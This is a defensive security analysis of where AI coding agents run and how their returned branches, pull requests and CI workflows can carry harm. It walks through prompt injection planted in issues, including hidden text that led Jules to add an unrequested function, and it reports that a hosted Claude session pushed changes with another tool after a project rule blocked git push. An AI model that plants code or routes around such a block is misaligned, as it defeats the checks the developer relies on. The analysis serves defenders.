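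Ruth's company can also prepare for a break-in at the vendor without the vendor's help. After the 2022 thefts, GitHub advised organisations to review the applications they had authorised, remove any they no longer needed and check their audit logs for unusual activity. If the company installs the vendor's app on one repository and knows who can remove it at the weekend, it can cut off the vendor's access at GitHub as soon as it hears of a break-in.

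## How the agent's work returns to the developer

A hosted task ends with a branch and usually a pull request to merge it. If Ruth has given the machine no private link, connector or live key, this is almost the only way a hijacked agent can still affect her laptop or the company's servers. The sixth premise, that this route doesn't carry harm back, is false as worded, because malicious code in the branch may be able to steal a lot when it runs somewhere else, even if there was nothing to steal on the hosted machine.

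According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, as it read in June 2026, Copilot leaves its changes on a branch, and the user decides whether to open a pull request, ask for revisions or discard the changes.

### Where the returned code runs

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to fix the failing invoicing test, and text planted in a bug report causes it to add a few lines of code to a file that both the program and its tests load. The code searches for credentials and sends out any it finds. It finds none on the hosted machine, but it can run again in production, in the project's build workflows or on Ruth's laptop.

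The lines reach production if someone merges the branch without spotting them. They then run wherever the company runs the invoicing program, beside the live payment key and the customers' data.

GitHub Actions may run the planted lines before anyone merges them, in the workflows that test each pull request. Some workflows can read the keys for publishing a package or updating a server, and if the test workflow can read such a key, so can the planted lines. A hijacked agent could also edit a workflow, and GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the `.github/workflows/` folder. Kurmi (2025) adds in *When AI Meets CI/CD* that an agent's comments on issues and pull requests can start workflows too. Kurmi's company sells a monitor for build machines, but the point doesn't depend on the product.

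Ruth may also run the agent's code herself to try the fix before approving it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) presents checking out the branch and editing it as an ordinary alternative to asking Copilot for changes. If she runs the tests in her own terminal, the code has access to her SSH key, her AWS login and the office VPN. The branch can also affect her machine before she runs any tests, because installing the project can run scripts named in the branch, and her editor may act on settings the agent wrote.

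### What each control blocks

GitHub documents more controls on returned work than the other vendors do, so Copilot is the best case to examine. The table shows what each control does about the planted lines.

| Control | Merging into the main branch | Workflows on the proposed change | Ruth's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot can push to only one branch | Stops the agent from skipping the pull request | No effect | No effect |
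| Workflows wait for a person's approval | No effect | Blocks them until someone clicks | No effect |
| The person who requested the work can't approve it | Adds a second reader, if the repository requires approvals | No effect | No effect |
| Signed commits | Show where the code came from | Same | Same |
| Automatic scans and AI review | May catch the lines | May catch them | May catch them |
| Ruth reads the changes in the browser first | Helps if she recognises the lines | Helps if she reads before approving the workflows | Helps if she recognises the lines |

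Only the measures in the last two rows help protect the laptop, and neither is a firm barrier, because GitHub can't control what Ruth does with a branch after she downloads it.

The workflow hold is the strongest control in the table. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so someone has to click a button before its workflows run. But the hold delays test results. GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that a repository's administrators can turn the hold off "despite the risks". GitHub warns in its documentation that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

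Even with the hold on, Ruth can't see whether the tests pass until she clicks the button that releases the workflows, and many people will click it to find out. The button is an approval prompt like the ones on her laptop, and developers probably tire of it in the same way. GitHub requires only write access to click it, so she can apparently release the workflows on a task she started herself.

The hold is also specific to Copilot, as far as the vendors' descriptions show. Claude Code pushes with Ruth's GitHub credential, so GitHub probably treats the branch as hers and starts the workflows immediately. Anthropic's auto-fix feature partly relies on this because it responds to failed checks.

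The important rule for merging is that the person who asks Copilot for a change can't approve the resulting pull request, according to Microsoft. GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened themselves, but Copilot is formally the author of its own pull requests. Without the additional rule, a developer could request a change and then approve it alone. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, or for a developer who works alone and can't require them.

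GitHub has since made it possible to meet the approval requirement without a second person. In September 2026 it announced, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that an approval from Copilot's reviewing feature can count towards the required number. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, and it announced no exception to stop Copilot from approving its own work. With the option on, in a repository that requires one approval, Ruth could merge an agent's change that no other person had read. In its application card, as of July, GitHub told customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews and never to replace them.

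Signed commits block none of the routes, because a hijacked agent's commits also carry a valid signature. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has signed each commit since April 2026, which shows that the agent made it and that nobody altered it afterwards. Each commit message also links to the session log, which is more useful to a reviewer who wants to check what the agent read before it wrote suspicious lines.

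Copilot also checks its own work before it finishes a pull request. It runs CodeQL (GitHub's tool for finding security flaws), looks for secrets, compares the project's dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities, and runs Copilot code review. These checks are on by default, though administrators can turn them off. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes two similar features, Code Review and Security Review. Users can request either in a comment, and code reviews, at least, can also run automatically. Teams can write review rules in `AGENTS.md`, a file in the repository. A hijacked agent could edit that file on its branch, so a person should read any change to it.

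Automatic checks are good at finding careless mistakes. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 security-related changes by agents and found the same few weaknesses recurring, including injection flaws and path traversal, which lets an outsider read files beyond the intended folder. Scanners look for these patterns but are less likely to recognise working code that was planted deliberately, and a list of known vulnerabilities won't include a malicious package published that morning. An AI reviewer might notice either, but it is also a model reading text that an attacker may have written, and that text could mislead it.

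### Hidden text in issues

Rehberger's attack on Jules shows how unwanted code can get into a branch without the developer seeing the instruction. Rehberger hid a request for an extra function in a GitHub issue whose visible text asked only for a harmless comment in the program's main function.

Jules makes this easier because a user can hand over an issue by adding the label "jules" to it. When Rehberger tried this on 15 August 2025, Jules copied the issue's text into the task, including the hidden characters, which its window didn't display either. Reading the issue carefully would not have helped Ruth, but reading the code would have, because the extra function appeared in the changes as ordinary text. A real attacker would choose a less conspicuous function than Rehberger's, which was named `TrustNoAI`.

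It is not clear whether the trick still works. According to Embrace The Red, the models began to follow hidden text often after the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and Rehberger expected better models to follow it more. He promised to update the post if Google replied, but it had no update as of March 2026. Google may have fixed the problem without telling him, but until it announces a fix, Jules users would be wise to assume the trick works.

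Copilot is better protected because GitHub filters out hidden characters. Microsoft says the filter also removes HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but anyone can read in the source. Copilot ignores comments from people without write access. These protections don't help when a colleague assigns Copilot a stranger's issue that contains a visible harmful instruction halfway down a long error log.

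### How much human review can bear

This leaves a lot to the reviewer of each pull request, and the number of pull requests is growing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents were starting 40% of the pull requests on GitHub by October 2026.

The best evidence on how AI coding affects code review comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year, and they went from about 21 pull requests a month each to about 44. Total volume rose 3.1 times, partly because the workforce grew, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

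Reviewers coped mostly by reading less closely and leaving work to automated tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

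If Ruth's company had started with 100 pull requests a month and followed the same path, it would now have 310. People would be reviewing about 211 of them, up from 89, but the number nobody reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99.

The firm had set a target and paid for unlimited AI tools, so review may have declined faster there than it would elsewhere. The decline also wasn't limited to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more. In both studies, when people did review an agent's code, they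 examined it more closely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same public GitHub repositories and found that most of the AI-generated ones got no review. When they did, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and people often took part by steering the agent instead of judging the code themselves. If the agent has been hijacked, a developer who steers it is relying on a compromised agent to correct its own work.

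*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a milder picture of open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than average in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of their low rate. Still, running several tasks at once is one of the main attractions of hosted machines, and Ruth should expect to give each task less attention too.

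Reviewers also focus on the wrong changes for catching an attacker. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that they take longer over agents' security-related pull requests and merge fewer of them. Malicious code would more likely arrive in a routine bug fix. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when developers work with AI, those who don't own the code get their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members, although they are the least likely to notice something out of place.

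### Why few reverts prove little

He and colleagues found no sign that lighter review let in more bad code. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and an optimist could fairly cite it to argue that the company had been doing more review than it needed.

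The revert rate is very weak evidence about planted code, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to one pull request and decides to undo it instead of repairing it. Planted lines can copy a key without breaking anything, so the invoicing tests would pass and nobody would have a reason to look for them. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

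The study's revert data are also too coarse to reveal rare backdoors. If one in 10,000 of its 196,212 pull requests had carried a backdoor, there would have been about 20, and even if the company had found and reverted every one, the share of reverts would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may be merged without human review. For security, the choice should depend on what the changed files can do when they run. Ruth could let an AI reviewer approve a correction to the help pages but require a person to review any change to workflows, install scripts, dependencies, editor settings or payments. GitHub's option to limit Copilot's approvals to certain files would support most of this policy, and a tired reviewer could then concentrate on a small part of the work.

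### A local agent's edits arrive sooner

A local agent edits files directly in Ruth's working folder, before any review. Her editor can act on the changes at once, and the next time she runs the tests in her own terminal, the planted lines run with all her access. Approval prompts are of limited help because each one covers a single action. Copilot's terminal version asks before it changes a file or runs a risky command, and since October it has offered a mode in which a model approves the requests it classes as clearly safe (GitHub, 2026). An edit to a file that the tests load would look safe to almost anyone, so it would probably be approved.

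The work then leaves the laptop in a pull request much like the hosted agent's, so weak review is just as dangerous. Workflows are slightly riskier with the local agent, because GitHub holds them when Copilot pushes but not when Ruth does.

Unlike a local agent, a hosted one lets the developer read the whole change in a browser before any of it is on her computer. She loses that advantage if she checks out every branch to see whether it works. She could instead let the hosted machine or a GitHub runner with no secrets run the tests, and download the code only after reading it. For changes she has to try by hand, such as a new invoice layout, she would need to run the branch in a local container or sandbox, which somebody would still have to maintain.

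## Customer-run machines and work that stays local

A company that trusts neither its developers' laptops nor a vendor's machines can supply its own. In a self-hosted environment, the agent's commands run on the company's infrastructure, while the vendor's service still starts the tasks and usually supplies the model.

*Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026) reports that Claude Code gained this option on 7 August 2026, as a public beta for Team and Enterprise customers. The customer starts a program called a runner on its own servers. When a developer chooses the customer's environment for a cloud session, Anthropic's control plane queues the session. A runner claims it, clones the repository and starts Claude Code on the customer's server. The runner makes only outbound connections, so Anthropic never connects into the customer's network. Anthropic says that the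 checked-out code, build files and secrets stay on the customer's servers. The prompts, replies and command output go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript.

Cursor and OpenAI also host the harness themselves. According to Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines*, a program on the customer's machine runs commands and edits files, while Cursor's cloud does the planning. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for companies that build their own agents, divides the work similarly. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes the harness as a copy of Codex that OpenAI hosts.

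OpenAI has also said it wants to run Codex agents in customers' own clouds, and that this was one reason it bought Ona. The purchase closed on 10 August, according to Landgraf's *Ona is joining OpenAI*, but the Codex cloud that OpenAI relaunched seven weeks later still seems to run on OpenAI's machines.

| Arrangement | Machine | Egress rules | Git credentials | What the vendor still runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
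| Claude Code self-hosted environment | Customer's servers | Customer's network | Customer's, or Anthropic's proxy for github.com | Control plane, transcripts and, by default, the model |
| Cursor self-hosted machine | Customer's server or a developer's own computer | Customer's firewall or proxy | Customer's | Harness, model access, transcripts |
| Copilot on the customer's runner | Customer's GitHub Actions runner | Customer's firewall | GitHub gives Copilot its own token | Control plane and model access |
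| OpenAI Agents API, self-hosted | Customer's choice, even a laptop | Customer's network | Customer's | Harness, model, session records |
| Developer's rented server | Rented by the developer | Whatever the developer sets up | Whatever the developer signs in with | Model and sign-in |

Customers who run agents on their own machines can lose limits on outgoing traffic without noticing. Cursor's network settings for hosted agents don't apply to customers' machines. GitHub has let Copilot run on customers' own runners since October 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners*, 2025), but Copilot's firewall doesn't work on them, and Copilot won't run there until the team turns the firewall off (GitHub, *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*). After that, only the company's own network rules limit where Copilot can connect. Anthropic tells customers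 to block all outgoing traffic except to listed hosts, and adds that its product can't check whether they have.

### A bank that keeps its code in-house

Suppose a bank forbids putting its source code on a third party's machines, which rules out all four hosted products. A developer there can still use a self-hosted environment to have Claude fix a failing test. A runner inside the bank clones the repository from the bank's own Git server and runs the test against an internal database. If Claude opens 12 of the repository's 4,000 files, the other 3,988 need never leave the bank.

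The text of those 12 files does leave, because Claude has to read them. Anthropic receives the text and keeps it in the transcript, and after a year of such tasks the transcripts could contain much of the program. The bank could send its model requests to Amazon Bedrock, which runs Claude in Amazon's cloud, but the conversation would still go to Anthropic in the events that each session sends back. Organisations with Zero Data Retention can't use self-hosted environments, according to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. Some banks probably have that setting for the same reason they have the rule.

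Whether self-hosting satisfies the rule therefore depends on the rule's wording. Self-hosting works for a bank that objects to a vendor holding and running the whole repository, but not for one that objects to any outside company seeing any code.

The bank also has to make sure that sessions go to its own machines. According to Anthropic, when a developer starts a cloud session from the terminal without having picked an environment, Claude Code uses Anthropic's hosted environment if it is on the developer's list. One command could then upload the repository to the kind of machine the rule forbids. An owner of the bank's Anthropic account can hide the hosted environments from everyone, and should do so before the first session. Cursor has a comparable setting that sends every cloud task to the customer's machines.

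Under a stricter rule, the bank could run the whole agent itself. Coder (2026), which sells software for company-run development machines, recommends running Codex's terminal program on them and getting the model through Bedrock. The bank's code then goes to Amazon, which the bank may already have approved, and no agent vendor needs to queue tasks or store transcripts. The bank gives up the vendor's hosted features, such as handing over a task from a phone. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* also mentions a version of Managed Agents, its service for building other kinds of agent, that customers run entirely on their own infrastructure. A bank that can't send code to any outside company would have to run the model too.

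Self-hosting doesn't make prompt injection less likely, and it can make the result worse. A hijacked agent on Anthropic's machine starts with one repository. On the bank's runner it starts inside the bank's network, near the internal services that were a reason for self-hosting. Anthropic's hardening instructions show how much of the isolation becomes the bank's job:

- Each session should have a new container, which the bank destroys afterwards. Anthropic's sample configurations for Kubernetes and Docker Compose let one runner handle four sessions, so a team that copies them has to change the number.
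- If the bank keeps a fixed set of runners, any session can read the secret that registers them. Whoever has it can pick up other people's queued sessions. Starting runners on demand keeps this secret on a separate server.
- The bank has to block sessions from reaching the internal address where a cloud server can get its own credentials.
- Anthropic's Git proxy works only with github.com. With its own Git server, the bank has to supply credentials, preferably a new short-lived one for each session.

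The bank can't limit an environment to particular staff, because any member of its Anthropic organisation can start a session there. If an owner also connects Slack channels to the environment, by default anyone in that Slack workspace can start one, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore advises putting data on a runner only if all of these people may read it. At a bank, where staff often may not see one another's data, this could rule out many of the internal systems that made self-hosting attractive.

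A bank with an experienced infrastructure team can do this work. Ruth's company probably can't spare the people, and a neglected runner on its office network could easily be more dangerous than a session on Anthropic's machines. Both vendors steer most customers towards hosted machines. Anthropic tells companies that self-host to assign engineers to setup and maintenance, and Cursor says in *Choose where Cloud Agents run* that its hosted version meets the needs of over 80% of customers. The vendors have an interest in giving this advice, but the list of duties supports it.

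### A developer's own rented server

A single developer can rent a small Linux server and run an agent there overnight. *Claude Code on a VPS* (Huryn, 2026) describes a typical setup, and Huryn also sells a managed version. The developer creates an ordinary user account on the server, installs Claude Code, signs in and leaves the session running after disconnecting. Anthropic's terms require the developer to sign in on the server rather than copy the Claude login from a laptop.

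No such rule covers the developer's other credentials. To clone a private repository, Huryn suggests either signing in to GitHub's command-line tool or using a deploy key, which can be limited to one repository. If Ruth signs in with the command-line tool because it is quicker, the server holds a token for all 200 of her company's repositories. If she then copies over her SSH keys and AWS login so that the tests pass, an attacker who hijacks the agent gets most of what they would have found on her laptop. Her personal files and other clients' projects are safer, but her credentials are now in two places. The server also lacks a vendor's network limit and credential proxy unless she builds her own, and nobody watches it overnight.

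Credentials can also reach the server without anyone copying them. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a developer who ran an agent on a Raspberry Pi with a GitHub token for a single repository. The developer asked the agent to clone an unrelated private repository, and it failed. Later the developer connected the VS Code editor to the same machine to debug something else and repeated the request, and the agent succeeded. While connected, the editor offers the developer's GitHub sign-in to every program running under the same user account on the remote machine, including the agent's.

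The agent's token had not changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The developer suggests either signing out of GitHub Copilot on such machines, which removes the access, or running the agent on a separate machine from the one used for programming. Using a separate machine is safer because other tools also forward credentials for convenience. Vendors' single-task machines mostly avoid the problem because developers rarely connect their own tools to them.

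"Self-hosted" can even mean the developer's own laptop. Cursor's *My Machines* explains how a developer can register a laptop as the machine for cloud agents. The task then appears in the browser like any other cloud task, but its commands run on the laptop, as they do with Claude Code's Remote Control. Cursor recommends this for reusing local files and settings that would be tedious to recreate. Those files and settings are often what a hijacked agent would look for.

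### Work that resists moving

Some work needs equipment that hosted machines don't have. Apple's tools for building iPhone apps run only on Macs, and Cursor's hosted machines run Ubuntu Linux on x86 processors. Copilot cloud agent can't use a Mac even if the customer supplies one. Cursor lets customers connect their own Macs or machines with graphics or ARM processors, and several companies rent out suitable machines. That is enough to build an app, but a bug that appears only on a phone at the developer's desk still has to be tested there.

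Copilot can work on a Windows machine, but its firewall, one of the hosted product's main protections, doesn't work there. GitHub therefore recommends Windows only where the customer has set up its own network controls.

Graphical programs are less of an obstacle than they were. On customer-run Macs and Linux machines, Cursor's agents can click through a program, take screenshots and let the developer watch. An agent can check that a button opens the right window, but Ruth has to judge whether her new invoice layout looks right, and she will probably want to make twenty small adjustments while looking at it. On her laptop, the page would reload in a second or two after each change. If each change takes an extra minute to go through GitHub and back, she waits an extra twenty minutes.

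Large projects can also be awkward to move. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* (2026), a Japanese consultancy's report on tests in late June, found that a session had to clone the whole repository even when the task concerned one folder. A company that keeps many programs in one repository therefore gives the agent all of them. With data, the problem may be permission more than size. Ruth's test database contains real customers' invoices, and she may not be allowed to copy them to a vendor.

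Quick conversation with the agent suffers too. When Classmethod ran its tests, cloud sessions had no commands for rewinding or branching a conversation, and users could not move a half-finished local conversation to the cloud. A session brought back to the laptop no longer synced with the cloud copy. The consultancy's tester also lost access to earlier cloud sessions after switching from a company plan to a personal one. Some of the complaints are out of date. For example, the tester found no way to share an environment's settings with a team, but by December an owner could create shared environments.

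Setup takes time even when it works. GitHub warns that letting Copilot discover and install a project's dependencies by trial and error can be "slow and unreliable", so somebody has to write the setup steps, which can run for at most 59 minutes. If one step fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work in the incomplete environment, which may leave it unable to run the tests. Pertschuk writes in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* that an agent may also need several minutes to rebuild its workspace for a follow-up request if its idle machine is gone. Cursor lets customers who run their own machines save and restore idle ones to avoid this.

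A hosted session can also behave differently under the same project rules. In Classmethod's tests, the project's settings forbade `git push`. Claude reported that the rule had blocked the command and that it had pushed the changes with a built-in GitHub tool instead. A team that uses such a rule on laptops to make a person approve every push would lose that check in the cloud. The hosted machine also lacked the security software that Classmethod's IT department installs on every laptop.

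### Using both

Most developers will probably run some agent work on vendor-hosted machines and some elsewhere. Cursor, which sells cloud agents and has a strong incentive to use them, reports that they create more than 60% of the pull requests it merges, so up to 40% come from elsewhere.

Anyone who runs even a few agent tasks on a laptop still needs a sandbox there, because the number of local tasks matters less than what each one can reach. Suppose Ruth sends 70 of her 100 monthly tasks to hosted machines and stops maintaining the sandbox. If an agent running one of the other 30 is hijacked, it can still take her SSH key, her AWS login and the other clients' projects. Those 30 may also be the riskier tasks, since she kept them local to give them access to the real database or the office network.

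Moving only the 70 routine tasks lets her keep the hosted environment nearly empty, with no secrets and a very short allowlist. For many developers this would reduce risk more than moving all 100. If she moved the other 30 as well to try to remove the remaining risk, she would have to give the hosted machine a database password, a private-network key and whatever else those tasks need. With only one environment, all 100 sessions could then use that access, including the 70 that needed only the code and some public packages. Two carefully separated environments would give a similar result, but she would have to maintain both and choose the right one every time.

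Routine tasks are also the ones that people leave unattended. An approval prompt is useless when nobody is there to read it, so a developer who wants a dependency update to run overnight on a laptop is tempted to switch the prompts off. Doing so carries little risk on a nearly empty hosted machine. When Ruth is at her desk adjusting an invoice layout, she can see what the agent does and interrupt it, and a local sandbox protects against much of what she misses. Dividing the work this way isn't perfect, because a routine bug fix can still come back with planted code in it.

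A strict sandbox kept for the 30 local tasks can also run the other 70, provided it simply refuses whatever its rules don't allow. A hosted machine would then mainly save Ruth the upkeep of those rules and let her close the laptop while tasks run.

Vendors are beginning to sell local and cloud sandboxes together. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a set of notes on GitHub's documentation, describes one of each for Copilot's terminal program, both in public preview. The local sandbox comes with the subscription, while GitHub charges for the cloud one by the second of computing time, so users have a small incentive to stay local.

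Sharing settings between hosted and local agents saves work but can spread a mistake from one to the other. According to Cursor, one team allowlist controls network access for both its hosted agents and its local sandbox. If an administrator adds a file-sharing site because a developer needs it locally, unattended hosted agents can use it too, unless their environment has a stricter setting.

### A sandbox inside the hosted machine

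An agent on a hosted machine can still run its commands inside a sandbox. Soldani treats instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as four separate layers, and calls confusion between them the most common cause of loss of control. A hosted virtual machine provides operating-system isolation. Adding a sandbox inside it can protect things on the machine from the agent's own commands.

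How much an inner sandbox helps depends on what else is on the machine. On a disposable machine that holds only a public repository, the agent could damage little besides its own work. On the bank's runner, an inner sandbox could stop commands from altering the scripts that start each session, or from connecting to internal services that other programs on the machine need. OpenAI requires one when a customer of the Agents API wants a model to approve the agent's actions automatically. The customer's container must then allow Codex to create a sandbox inside it, according to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. Codex starts from a profile that lets commands write only in the workspace and restricts their network access. If the reviewing model wrongly approves an action, the container still limits the damage.

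A repository can turn off the inner sandbox, because Claude Code reads settings committed to the project. Before a session starts, Anthropic's runner scans for the setting that does this and for settings that would give the agent access outside its workspace. If it finds any, by default it records a warning and starts the session anyway. The bank should choose the stricter mode, which refuses to start the session. Even in that mode, the scan doesn't cover hooks or connectors defined in the repository.

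Claude Code's sandbox leaves most files readable by default, so on a fixed set of runners, the secret that registers runners would still be exposed unless the bank blocked access to that file. Keeping the secret off the machine is more reliable, and Worty and Madder's escape from the agent's sandbox on OpenAI's build system also supports this approach.
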